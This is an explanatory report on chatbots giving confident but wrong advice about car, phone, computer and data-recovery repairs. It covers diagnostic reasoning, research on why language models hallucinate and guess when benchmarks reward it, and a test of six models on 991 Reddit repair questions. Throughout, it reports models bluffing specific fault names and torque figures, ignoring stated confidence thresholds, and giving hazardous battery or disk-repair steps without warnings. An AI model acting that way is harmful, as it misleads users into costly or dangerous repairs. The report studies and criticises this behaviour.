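# Confident but wrong chatbot advice in repair and maintenance work

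## How a fault is diagnosed and what a chatbot has to work with

People who repair cars, appliances, electronics, wiring and industrial machines now often ask a chatbot what is wrong and how to fix it. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on text that answers by generating likely words, sometimes after searching documents. Many of its answers are useful, but others give the wrong fault, a part that does not exist or a dangerous order of work, and they sound just as confident as the correct ones. In this report, "practitioner" means anyone who acts on these answers, including owners doing their own repairs, mechanics, apprentices, electricians and plant operators. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrong advice on phone and computer repair can ruin the device, create a battery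 hazard or permanently destroy data.

### From symptom to repair

When a customer says a car will not start, the engine may be turning without catching, or it may not be turning at all. The first step in *Engine Does Not Crank*, a guide from ALLDATA, which sells repair information to workshops, is to ask the customer which it is. If the starter motor turns the engine over (mechanics call this cranking) but the engine will not run, it may lack fuel or spark. If the engine does not crank, the fault may be in the battery, the cables, the starter motor or the circuit that switches the starter on.

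If the engine does not crank, the mechanic measures the battery voltage during an attempt to start it. A reading below 9.6 volts points to a battery that is flat or cannot hold its charge. If the battery passes, Vehicle Service Pros' *Why Doesn’t the Engine Crank Over?* has the mechanic, in order, confirm that the starter receives its signal, check that the engine is free to turn (a seized air-conditioning compressor can hold it still), and measure how much voltage the cables lose. The mechanic replaces any cable that loses more than 200 millivolts, the limit given in Vehicle Service Pros' *Intermittent No-Crank*.

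The symptom is what the owner notices, here an engine that does not turn. The cause is the defect behind it, perhaps a corroded cable. A test is an observation whose result depends on the cause, and a specification is the figure used to judge a reading, such as the 200 millivolts. The repair comes last, once a test has confirmed the cause. Someone who reads "won't crank" and answers "replace the starter" has gone straight from symptom to repair without testing for the cause. The answer may still be right, because starters do fail.

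In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) built a probability model of a car that will not start. It had nine named faults, three catch-all causes and ten possible findings, ranked from least to most expensive to obtain. They ran 116 simulated cases. When the only finding was that the engine did not start, which is all an owner tells a chatbot by typing "my car won't start", an average of seven faults tied as most plausible. With all ten findings, the average fell to 1.21. Even then, the model gave the true fault a probability of only about one half, because some faults produced the same findings.

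### Why the order of steps matters

The most likely fault is often not the best one to check first. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) shows that a practitioner minimizes the expected cost of the whole job by checking components in descending order of p/C, where p is the probability that a component has failed and C is the cost of checking it. This result assumes that exactly one component has failed and that the cost of checking a component does not depend on earlier steps.

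In an invented example, a loose cable has a 20% chance of being the cause and takes 2 minutes to check, while a failed starter has a 50% chance and takes 40 minutes. Checking the starter first takes 40 minutes, plus 2 more in the half of cases where the starter is sound, for an average of 41. Checking the cable first takes 2 minutes, plus 40 more in the 80% of cases where the cable is tight, for an average of 34. The cable therefore comes first, although it is the less likely cause. Breese and Heckerman also allow for observations that test more than one part at once, such as switching on the radio or the headlights to see whether the electrical system has power.

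The rule minimises cost, but safety can override it. The heavy cable at the starter is live even with the ignition off, so anyone unbolting it has to disconnect the battery first, whatever the ratio. Order also affects the evidence, because a repair or a changed setting can make earlier observations out of date. Advice can therefore be bad because its steps are in the wrong order, even if each step is correct.

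### Why the exact variant matters

General guides soon lack the detail a practitioner needs, which is information about the particular machine. General Motors' *No Crank No Start* (2020) is a two-page bulletin that covers only 2018 model-year pickups and large SUVs with one particular engine, built up to 1 November 2018. On these vehicles the battery cable may be loose where it bolts to the starter, and some technicians will find no fault code, the number that a car's computer stores when it detects a problem. The remedy is to tighten one nut to 12.0 newton-metres, give or take 0.3, and requires no parts. If the nut is already tight, the technician has to go back to the company's full service information.

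A wrong diagnosis could easily pass for a right one here. Fitting a new starter would involve undoing that nut and tightening it again, so the truck would start. The owner would have paid for a starter, and everyone would believe the old one had failed.

Some of the same trucks have a second documented no-crank fault. Vehicle Service Pros' *Chevy No Crank Condition Caused by Loss of Voltage* (2023) covers the 2018 Tahoe, among other vehicles, and the General Motors bulletin covers that model too. With this fault, the computer may store any of several fault codes, and someone near the vehicle may hear a relay clicking. Two owners of the same model could type the same description and need different repairs. Checking for fault codes and listening for the relay would help tell the two faults apart.

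On another maker's cars, even "check the battery" is ambiguous. FCA US's *No Crank, No Start, Start Stop Inoperative* (2025) covers vehicles with a main and an auxiliary battery. If the supply to the engine computer drops far enough to reset it when the driver turns the key, the engine will not crank. Technicians who find the relevant codes inspect both batteries, their connections and 150-amp fuses at named places under the bonnet and at the rear. FCA US adds that the fault may have appeared after a recent service or jump start, so the car's history is also evidence.

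### Service documentation and who can read it

Bulletins like these supplement a machine's main service documentation, which consists of the maker's manuals, wiring diagrams, specifications and diagnostic flowcharts. A workshop manual typically directs the reader from a symptom to a test procedure. Saab WIS Online's *Symptoms*, for example, has separate entries for a starter solenoid (the electrical switch on the starter) that does not click and for one that clicks while the engine does not turn, so the mechanic has to listen for the click to choose the right entry.

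Anyone can read the General Motors and FCA US documents, because the US road-safety regulator posts them online. But General Motors warns that its bulletins are for professional technicians, who have the tools, safety instructions and know-how, and not for a "do-it-yourselfer". Most of the fuller manuals have to be paid for. Ratchet+Wrench (2026), a US trade magazine, surveyed more than 430 owners and managers of repair shops. Over 80% said they subscribed to a repair information service, and over 80% said they had access to the manufacturers' own information.

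Repair shops don't always use the information they can get. Endeavor Business Intelligence's *Technology Adoption Within Automotive Repair Shops* (2026), produced in partnership with the parts retailer AutoZone, surveyed about 300 US shops. It found that 75% used online service information of some kind, but only 26% used information from the vehicle makers. In a survey by the diagnostic-tool company TOPDON, 73% of technicians called limited access to makers' data their biggest challenge, according to Dealership Guy's *Limited OEM data access tops list of auto technician frustrations* (2025) (OEM, original equipment manufacturer, means the maker). TOPDON has an interest in that answer, but Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which repairers struggle to get documentation. If a language model learned mostly from public text, its training data probably includes many forum posts about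 cars that will not start, but may not include the manual page for the car in question.

### What reaches the chatbot

A chatbot usually receives a typed description, perhaps with a photo. FixMyCar, a British site where drivers find garages, tested ChatGPT with the kind of questions drivers ask. Garage Talk's *Can we trust AI with car repair diagnosis and advice?* reproduces them. One was a single sentence about a knocking sound when driving, followed by a request for a diagnosis. Another was about a smell of burning rubber. Neither gave the car's model, its mileage or when the trouble began. A mechanic would listen to the knock and find out whether it changed with engine speed or wheel speed.

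Sylvain Borré, who runs the Australian servicing chain mycar, says in Lagonsin (2026), *AI advice reshapes car servicing decisions in Australia*, that AI tools work from the prompt alone and cannot assess the whole vehicle. He is right about this, though his business competes with do-it-yourself repair. A chatbot has no measurements, sounds, smells or machine history unless the user supplies them, and a user who does not own a voltmeter, or does not know that the voltage matters, will not supply a voltage reading. Rahman and colleagues found that many of the 991 repair questions they collected from Reddit lacked information needed for a diagnosis. They had already excluded posts that depended on a picture and had too little text, so the questions people actually send are likely to be even less complete.

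A good description helps a great deal. In *Chatbot mechanics*, Dudley-Nicholson reports the case of Claire Cunningham, a Brisbane driver whose 2021 Kia had a fault that mechanics could not resolve in four visits. The windows stopped working and the speakers went muffled a few hours after rain or a car wash. Cunningham gave ChatGPT the history, and it produced a checklist that she took to a mechanic. The checklist helped them find a broken door seal when they inspected the car.

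Developers and users have two ways of dealing with the missing information, grounding and abstention. Grounding means giving a model service documentation and telling it to answer from that, which is how companies build assistants on manuals. The documentation can supply the limit of 200 millivolts, but not the reading from the cable. Abstention means that the model asks for more information or refers the case to someone else instead of naming a fix. If a user writes only "my car won't start", replying with ALLDATA's opening question to the customer would be a sound abstention.

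### How many people ask

Surveys of drivers give very different figures, and companies in the car trade ran most of them. FixMyCar asked over 2,500 visitors to its own site, and 16% had used AI for information about car problems or repairs in the previous 12 months. In the United States, AmericanTrucks' *How Car Owners Are Using AI To Fix Their Rides* (2025) found that 43% of 1,000 drivers had used ChatGPT to help with an installation or a repair, and that 64% of those who used AI reported a successful fix. AmericanTrucks sells truck parts and gains when people do their own work. In June 2026, a mycar survey of 2,025 Australian vehicle owners found that 47% used AI tools to help decide how to service their vehicles, which is a much broader question than whether they did the work themselves by following a chatbot's instructions.

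The American 43% looks too high for drivers in general. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) put chatbot use for any purpose at about half of adults in February 2026, some months after the American survey. If both figures held for the same population, nearly nine in ten chatbot users would have asked ChatGPT for help with a vehicle. The sample's youth explains little of this. Only 6% were baby boomers, but by the survey's figures for each generation, raising their share to a quarter would lower overall use by about three percentage points. The survey more likely reached people who were already keen on AI or on working on their own cars. The British figure may be too low, since visitors to a site for finding garages may be less inclined to do the work themselves. A substantial minority of drivers ask chatbots for help, but these surveys cannot establish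 the share more precisely.

The evidence on professionals is better. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 14,000 US workers, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026 and weighted to match the national workforce. By May 2026, 45% of all workers used generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs. Over the whole period, the share was 11.2% among general maintenance and repair workers and 13.1% in a catch-all group of other installation, maintenance and repair workers. The paper's summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), gives a much higher share, 75.7%, for repairers of computers and office machines. These shares count any use at work, including writing to customers. For the task of inspecting electrical or electronic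 systems for defects, the survey recorded no use, but that result may rest on as few as 20 workers.

Trade surveys give higher figures. Bourne AI, an AI company, commissioned a survey of 1,000 skilled-trade workers in the United States, Britain, Germany and France in May and June 2026. Of these, 32.7% used a consumer AI assistant when they needed information on a job. Plumbing & Mechanical's *New Survey Reveals the Job Tradespeople Most Want AI to Solve* (2026) gives 42% for heating, plumbing, electrical and facilities work. The automotive share was 36%, but Collision Repair Mag's *Labour Survey* notes that it was based on only 44 people, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Endeavor Business Intelligence found that 22% of US repair shops used AI assistants, but its question was about shop management, and its examples of use are rewording recommendations for customers,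 making advertisements and streamlining procedures. The toolmaker DEWALT (2026) reports 8% in US construction, a neighbouring field.

The lowest estimate comes from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which found almost no measurable use in installation and repair jobs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *AI Exposure*. Bick and colleagues distrust measures based on chat records because the records seldom reveal the user's occupation, so a mechanic's question can end up in a general category such as gathering information. Their own survey deserves the most weight for professionals, because it covers the whole workforce and isn't tied to a product. It also shows little sign of a rush to use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that generative AI saved about 1.5% of working hours in installation, maintenance and repair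 jobs in the second quarter of 2026, down from 2.0% at the end of 2024.

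## Why a model names a fix when it does not know the fault

A chatbot that receives only "my car won't start" cannot tell a flat battery from a loose cable, but it can still write a full diagnosis. Models do this partly because of what they learn from their training text and partly because of how developers score their answers.

### Symptom and remedy pairs

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text which words are likely to come next. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer errors.

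In much of the repair text online, one person describes a symptom and another names a remedy. A model learns these pairs in pretraining, along with how often each occurs. In an invented example, threads about cars that will not start blame the battery in 40% of cases, the starter in 25%, a cable in 15% and something else in the other 20%. A model could learn those proportions exactly and still have no information about a particular user's car. If it always wrote the most likely remedy, it would name the battery every time and, assuming the threads are right and typical, mislead 60% of the people who asked. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, weighted by probability, so some users would read about the battery and others about the starter. With either method, the answer would leave out how likely the remedy is to be right.

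The random choice becomes visible when someone repeats a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Details in the question narrow the choice. Mentioning a 2018 Tahoe and a clicking relay makes one documented fault much more likely than the rest. When the question is vague, the choice depends on overall frequencies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) adds that models can misread an unclear prompt or alter information to suit what the user seems to want.

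The confident tone also comes from the training text. It contains many sentences telling someone to replace a part or tighten a bolt, so a model can reproduce their form almost perfectly, whether or not the part or number is right. It probably contains few admissions of ignorance, because people who don't know what is wrong with a stranger's car mostly don't reply.

Some of the pairs are also wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors from their training text, and a popular remedy that doesn't work is one such error. An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala left this problem out. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory counted anything in the source documents as a fact, so a model that repeated a useless remedy from a forum would have made no error.

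### Why rare specifications go wrong more often

The advice to clean and tighten a corroded battery terminal appears on thousands of pages and also follows from general facts about electricity. The torque for the starter nut on certain General Motors trucks, 12.0 newton-metres, may appear in only one bulletin. A model that did not retain that figure has little else to work it out from, but it can still easily write a sentence that gives a torque value.

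Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. They imagine testing a model's judgment on an equal mix of correct answers and random errors. They prove that a model fresh from pretraining will write wrong answers at a rate at least about twice its error rate on that test, provided that there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. A model that can't tell correct torque figures from incorrect ones will misjudge about half of them. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so nearly all the torque figures it writes will be wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

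For facts that follow no pattern, the paper gives a simpler estimate. The error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it. The estimate is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

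Repair data only partly fit this estimate. A pinout, which shows what each pin of a connector does, is close to arbitrary. Torque figures follow a pattern, since they depend on the size and material of the bolt, so a guess may be close. But General Motors allows only 0.3 newton-metres either way, so a close guess is still wrong. A model can also give the correct figure for a similar engine. That figure is real, unlike a fabrication (a part, figure or step that does not exist), but it is no more useful to the owner.

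Despite these results, false answers are avoidable. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, the researchers' term for producing a plausible falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, also says that a model can abstain when a question has no answer it could find.

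### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong guess loses nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

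The paper's remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The developer chooses a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

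Suppose a car's problem has four equally likely causes, so that p = 0.25 for each, and the threshold is 0.75. A wrong answer loses 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score for naming one cause is 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, against 0 for "I don't know". Without a penalty for wrong answers, the same guess has an expected score of +0.25. The table shows how the expected score changes as tests rule out causes.

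| Chance that the named fault is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Wrong answer costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Wrong answer costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (four equally likely causes) | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 0.5 (two causes left) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.95 (a test has confirmed the cause) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In Henrion and colleagues' simulated cars, the true fault had a probability of only about 0.5 even with the full set of findings. That would not justify naming one fault if the threshold for doing so were 0.75.

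### Objections to the scoring argument

Naming an unlikely cause can be good repair advice, because Breese and Heckerman's rule can put a quick check first. If a cable has only a 20% chance of being the cause, "check the cable first" can still be sound advice, but "your cable is loose" is a bluff. A test that marks only the named fault would give both the same score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, makes a similar exception for writing software, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues accept that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover every response, because a model can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They also accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. For example,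 checking a cable unnecessarily takes a few minutes, while replacing a starter unnecessarily costs the price of the part.

The formal theory also does not fully cover many repair questions, because it judges an answer from the prompt and the response alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. A repair question that omits the model year also lacks needed context. The scoring argument still holds, since a missing detail lowers p, but the estimate based on facts that appear only once does not account for missing details.

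Giving the model access to documents does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

The 2025 paper proves that guessing raises benchmark scores, but it does not show that this is why commercial models guess. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and the paper places much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. Some experimental evidence from training does support its explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

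The evidence is worse for the proposal to state the threshold in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four families of small open models, each at three stages of post-training, on short factual questions. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. They also abstained on questions they could have answered, since the same models got between 35% and 61% right when Moon told them never to abstain.

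The models' lack of information about their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

Larger models do somewhat better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the scoring paper, appeared in *Nature*. According to Moon, the four leading models in its case study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that never answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering raises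 the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. Moon reports that such penalties only partly shifted abstention.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why guessing is rewarded still holds, but stating a confidence threshold does not reliably prevent guessing. A driver who adds "only answer if you are 90% sure" cannot rely on the chatbot to apply that threshold. Explicitly inviting it to say "I don't know" is more likely to change the reply, though this may also suppress some correct answers.

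### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis that measures guessing directly. The test began with 6,000 difficult questions that have short, exact answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. The models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The main score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

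Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and unattempted answers. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. It is not an overall error rate, because it excludes correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the rate in October 2026 as 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Claude and OpenAI figures are for maximum effort, and the Gemini figures are for high effort.

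Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's main score of 48 and its 50% rate imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. The gap between the two models is large on either measure, but Claude Opus 5.5's errors look much less frequent as a share of all questions.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

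Google's low figures are recent. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so that figure and the recent 4% aren't strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Developers can evidently make a model guess much less, but greater ability doesn't reduce guessing by itself. Carbon answers more questions correctly than Argon and also guesses more often when it fails.

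Error rates for repair questions have to come from tests of repair questions, and this test covers six other subject areas: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a group that combines science, engineering and mathematics. A question about the heating value of coke resembles one about a torque figure, but not a request for a diagnosis from an incomplete description. Ordinary use could also produce fewer errors than the test, because a chatbot that can search the web may find the bulletin, or more, because few drivers tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, as the test does.

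### Whether assured wording means a correct answer

Research on models' confidence gives practitioners little reason to trust a diagnosis worded "it is definitely the starter" more than one worded "it could be the starter".

Models have some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability that the model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was correct, but the match was worse after post-training. Moon found a similar change between two stages of post-training. The first stage trains a model on example answers, and the second trains it to favour the kind of reply that evaluators prefer. From the first stage to the second, the probability that models gave to their chosen option rose by about nine percentage points relative to their accuracy.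 This suggests that the training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use can also make it overconfident, although the comparison does not prove that preference training was the cause, and a model's internal probabilities are not the same as the confidence of its wording.

Moon also asked the models to state in words how likely their answers were to be correct. A model that acted on these estimates would answer whenever its estimate was above the threshold and abstain whenever it was below. The models answered only about six percentage points more often when their estimates were above the threshold than when they were below, so their stated confidence was a poor guide even to whether they would answer.

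A precise answer is no safer. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". A reply of 12.0 newton-metres looks the same whether the figure came from the General Motors bulletin or a guess. Alansari and Luqman point out that early language models' errors were easier to spot because the text was often nonsensical, and that fluent writing has removed this warning sign.

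Automatic checks also miss some errors. Alansari and Luqman report that methods that flag uncertain answers often miss an error when the model is confident in it, and that methods that compare several answers to the same question have trouble detecting subtle factual mistakes. Repeating a question about a torque setting can reveal an error if the figures differ, but not if the model gives the same wrong figure each time.

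Developers can also withhold a model's low-confidence answers instead of relying on the model to abstain. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld answers whose estimates fell below a threshold. When the adjustment used the test questions themselves, this method did better at a threshold of 0.5 than instructing the model to answer or abstain. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of general-knowledge questions and applied them to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A confidence score that works on general knowledge could therefore mislead people about wiring or torque figures unless the developer has also checked it on repair questions.

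## Tests of chatbot answers to repair questions

The most direct evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who put their 991 Reddit repair questions to six language models and compared the answers with technicians' solutions. On average, even the best model's answers were only slightly better than partly accurate. Three of the six models failed the safety check on more than three-quarters of the phone questions. In contrast, working mechanics who tried chatbots on car problems found almost nothing wrong, and most drivers who followed AI advice reported a successful fix. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different standards for a good answer.

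### 991 questions about phones, computers and lost data

Rahman and colleagues favoured posts with many comments and upvotes when choosing the questions. The final set has 350 questions on data recovery (getting files back from failed or erased storage), 335 on phones and 306 on computers. In each area, a technician with over ten years' experience wrote a solution to every question and could consult the five most popular Reddit comments. A second technician then reviewed the solutions and could revise them.

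The reviewers changed only 31 of the 991 solutions. The solutions may have been good, but people also tend to accept a finished answer when they are shown one. Having two technicians write separate solutions to the same post would have shown how often experts disagree.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 and three that anyone can download: DeepSeek 3.2, Qwen 3.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each answered in English and in Bangla. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and 0 or 1 for safety. It received the technician's solution only when scoring correctness.

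The table gives the English results. The figures are averages over all the questions in each area, calculated from the paper's results for each type of fault.

| Model | Correctness, phones | Correctness, computers | Correctness, data recovery | Judged safe, phones | Judged safe, computers | Judged safe, data recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 3.39 | 3.38 | 75% | 88% | 96% |
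| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.95 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 57% | 79% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.04 | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.69 | 2.98 | 2.54 | 18% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.64 | 2.89 | 2.86 | 13% | 36% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.35 | 47% | 76% | 76% |

On the correctness scale, 2 means major mistakes or missing information, 3 means partly accurate but missing important technical points, and 4 means accurate overall with small omissions. GPT-5.4's average is closer to 3, and Llama's is closer to 2. Because the scale mixes errors with omissions and the paper publishes only averages, readers can't tell how many answers named the wrong fault. An average of 3.4 could come from mostly middling answers or from a mix of excellent and useless ones.

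The paper also combines the four criteria into an overall score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on data recovery in English, but this does not mean that 84% of its answers were right. Correctness makes up a quarter of the overall score, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 for correctness. High marks for safety and completeness raised its overall score.

Those completeness marks may be too high. GPT-5.4 averaged between about 4.4 and 4.8 in the three areas, where 5 means that the answer covers nearly all the important steps. But when the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was also given the technician's solution, it found important points missing. The two scales are worded differently, but GPT-5.4 mini may also fail to detect missing steps when it has no solution to compare against.

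The correlations fit this explanation. Across all 11,892 answers, correctness had almost no relation to safety (a rank correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order) or to practicality (0.11). Practicality and safety were much more closely correlated (0.63). Rahman and colleagues conclude that technical quality does not guarantee safe advice, which may well be true. But practicality and safety are among the criteria that the judge scored without the technician's solution, so a clear, sensible-looking answer that named the wrong fault could score well on both.

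Most models did worse in Bangla than in English. On computer repair, average correctness across the six models fell from 3.0 in English to 2.6 in Bangla, and GPT-5.4's safety score fell from 88% to 76%. DeepSeek's correctness on data recovery dropped from 3.0 to 2.3. The judge also had to process Bangla, so some of the fall may be due to its difficulty with the language. The Bangla questions were translated from English, and people who write in Bangla may describe a broken phone differently.

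### Recurring errors

Rahman and colleagues read low-scoring answers and listed the kinds of error they found, but they do not report how common each kind was. Most of the errors described here come from GPT-5.4's answers, although it was the best model in the test.

In data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended repair software before the owner had copied the drive. A failing hard drive can stop for good while in use, so a technician first copies whatever is still readable and then works on the copy. Disk repair utilities write changes to the drive itself. If an external drive has begun to click and its folders no longer open, an owner who starts with a repair utility may lose photographs that a copy would have saved. The utility might be reasonable once a copy exists.

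In answers about phone repair, GPT-5.4 often missed damage to the circuit board. Someone who changes a screen can tear a connector off the board, and the copper pads that held it may come off too, leaving nothing for a new connector to attach to. A technician checks whether current can still pass, then rebuilds the pad or bridges the gap with a fine wire. GPT-5.4's weaker answers often left out these steps, so an owner could keep buying new screens when the fault is in the board.

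One question about an iPhone 12 mini was hard for several models. Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising the owner's face, had failed after someone removed and refitted the sensor assembly while replacing the battery. Answers to such questions were often incomplete or generic. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Apple controls the calibration tools, diagnostic software and documents for this repair.

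GPT-5.4 tended to treat computer failures that look alike as the same problem and to overlook the physical clue that would distinguish them. For example, a laptop with a dark screen may have lost only its backlight, or it may not be starting at all. If a torch held against the screen reveals a faint picture, the computer is running and the backlight is the likely fault. Advice that treats both cases as "no display" can lead the owner to reinstall software when the laptop needs a new panel.

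GPT-5.4 also gave instructions for hazardous battery procedures and technician-level repairs without saying when an owner should hand the job to a professional. Most phone batteries are glued in place, and a metal tool pushed under one can puncture it and start a fire. Many owners should not try to pry out a swollen battery at all. For computers, the model sometimes gave long lists of commands when it should have advised replacing the machine, because repairing the board was unrealistic.

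Llama's errors were mostly omissions. Its answers named the battery, display or charging system as the likely area but left out the tests that would narrow the fault down. The models did better on problems where the owner could see the damage or take a simple electrical measurement, and on recovering encrypted data, which has a well-defined procedure.

### What the safety scores measure

The judge had to assess whether an answer was safe and unlikely to cause damage, electrical risk or harmful actions "for a non-expert user", and an answer that was "potentially harmful" received 0. Correct instructions for replacing a battery could therefore receive 0 for lacking a warning about punctures, the same score as an instruction to heat the battery with a blowtorch. Claude's 18% on phones therefore does not mean that 82% of its answers told people to do something dangerous.

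Rahman and colleagues found that Claude's failures commonly involved insufficient warnings about such things as batteries, liquid damage, firmware updates and invasive repairs. Their paper doesn't separate these answers from those that recommended a harmful act. Leaving out a warning is a failure when the reader has never opened a phone. Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026) also count it as a failure in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*. Their contest was to find questions on which a car-manual assistant left out the manual's warnings. But a technician who already knows the hazard loses little from the omission, so the same answer can be adequate for them and unsafe for someone less experienced.

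The instruction to the six models probably made their answers worse. Rahman and colleagues told them to reply in "one concise paragraph" and to "work with the information given". The first phrase left little room for warnings, and the second discouraged the models from asking for a missing detail, which is often the best reply to an incomplete post. In effect, the test left out abstention. Ordinary chatbot conversations have no such limits, so the safety scores may understate how safe the models are in everyday use. The scores still show a difference between the models because all six had the same instruction, although a model that followed "concise" more strictly than the others would have lost more marks.

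The models also had to give a confidence figure with each answer. The paper does not compare these figures with the correctness scores, so it does not show whether confident repair answers were more often right.

### Whether the judge favoured its own family

GPT-5.4 came first, but the judge was GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from the same company, which may have favoured it. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference. But GPT-5.4 mini was not marking its own answers, and the medical test could not establish whether judges also favour other models from the same family.

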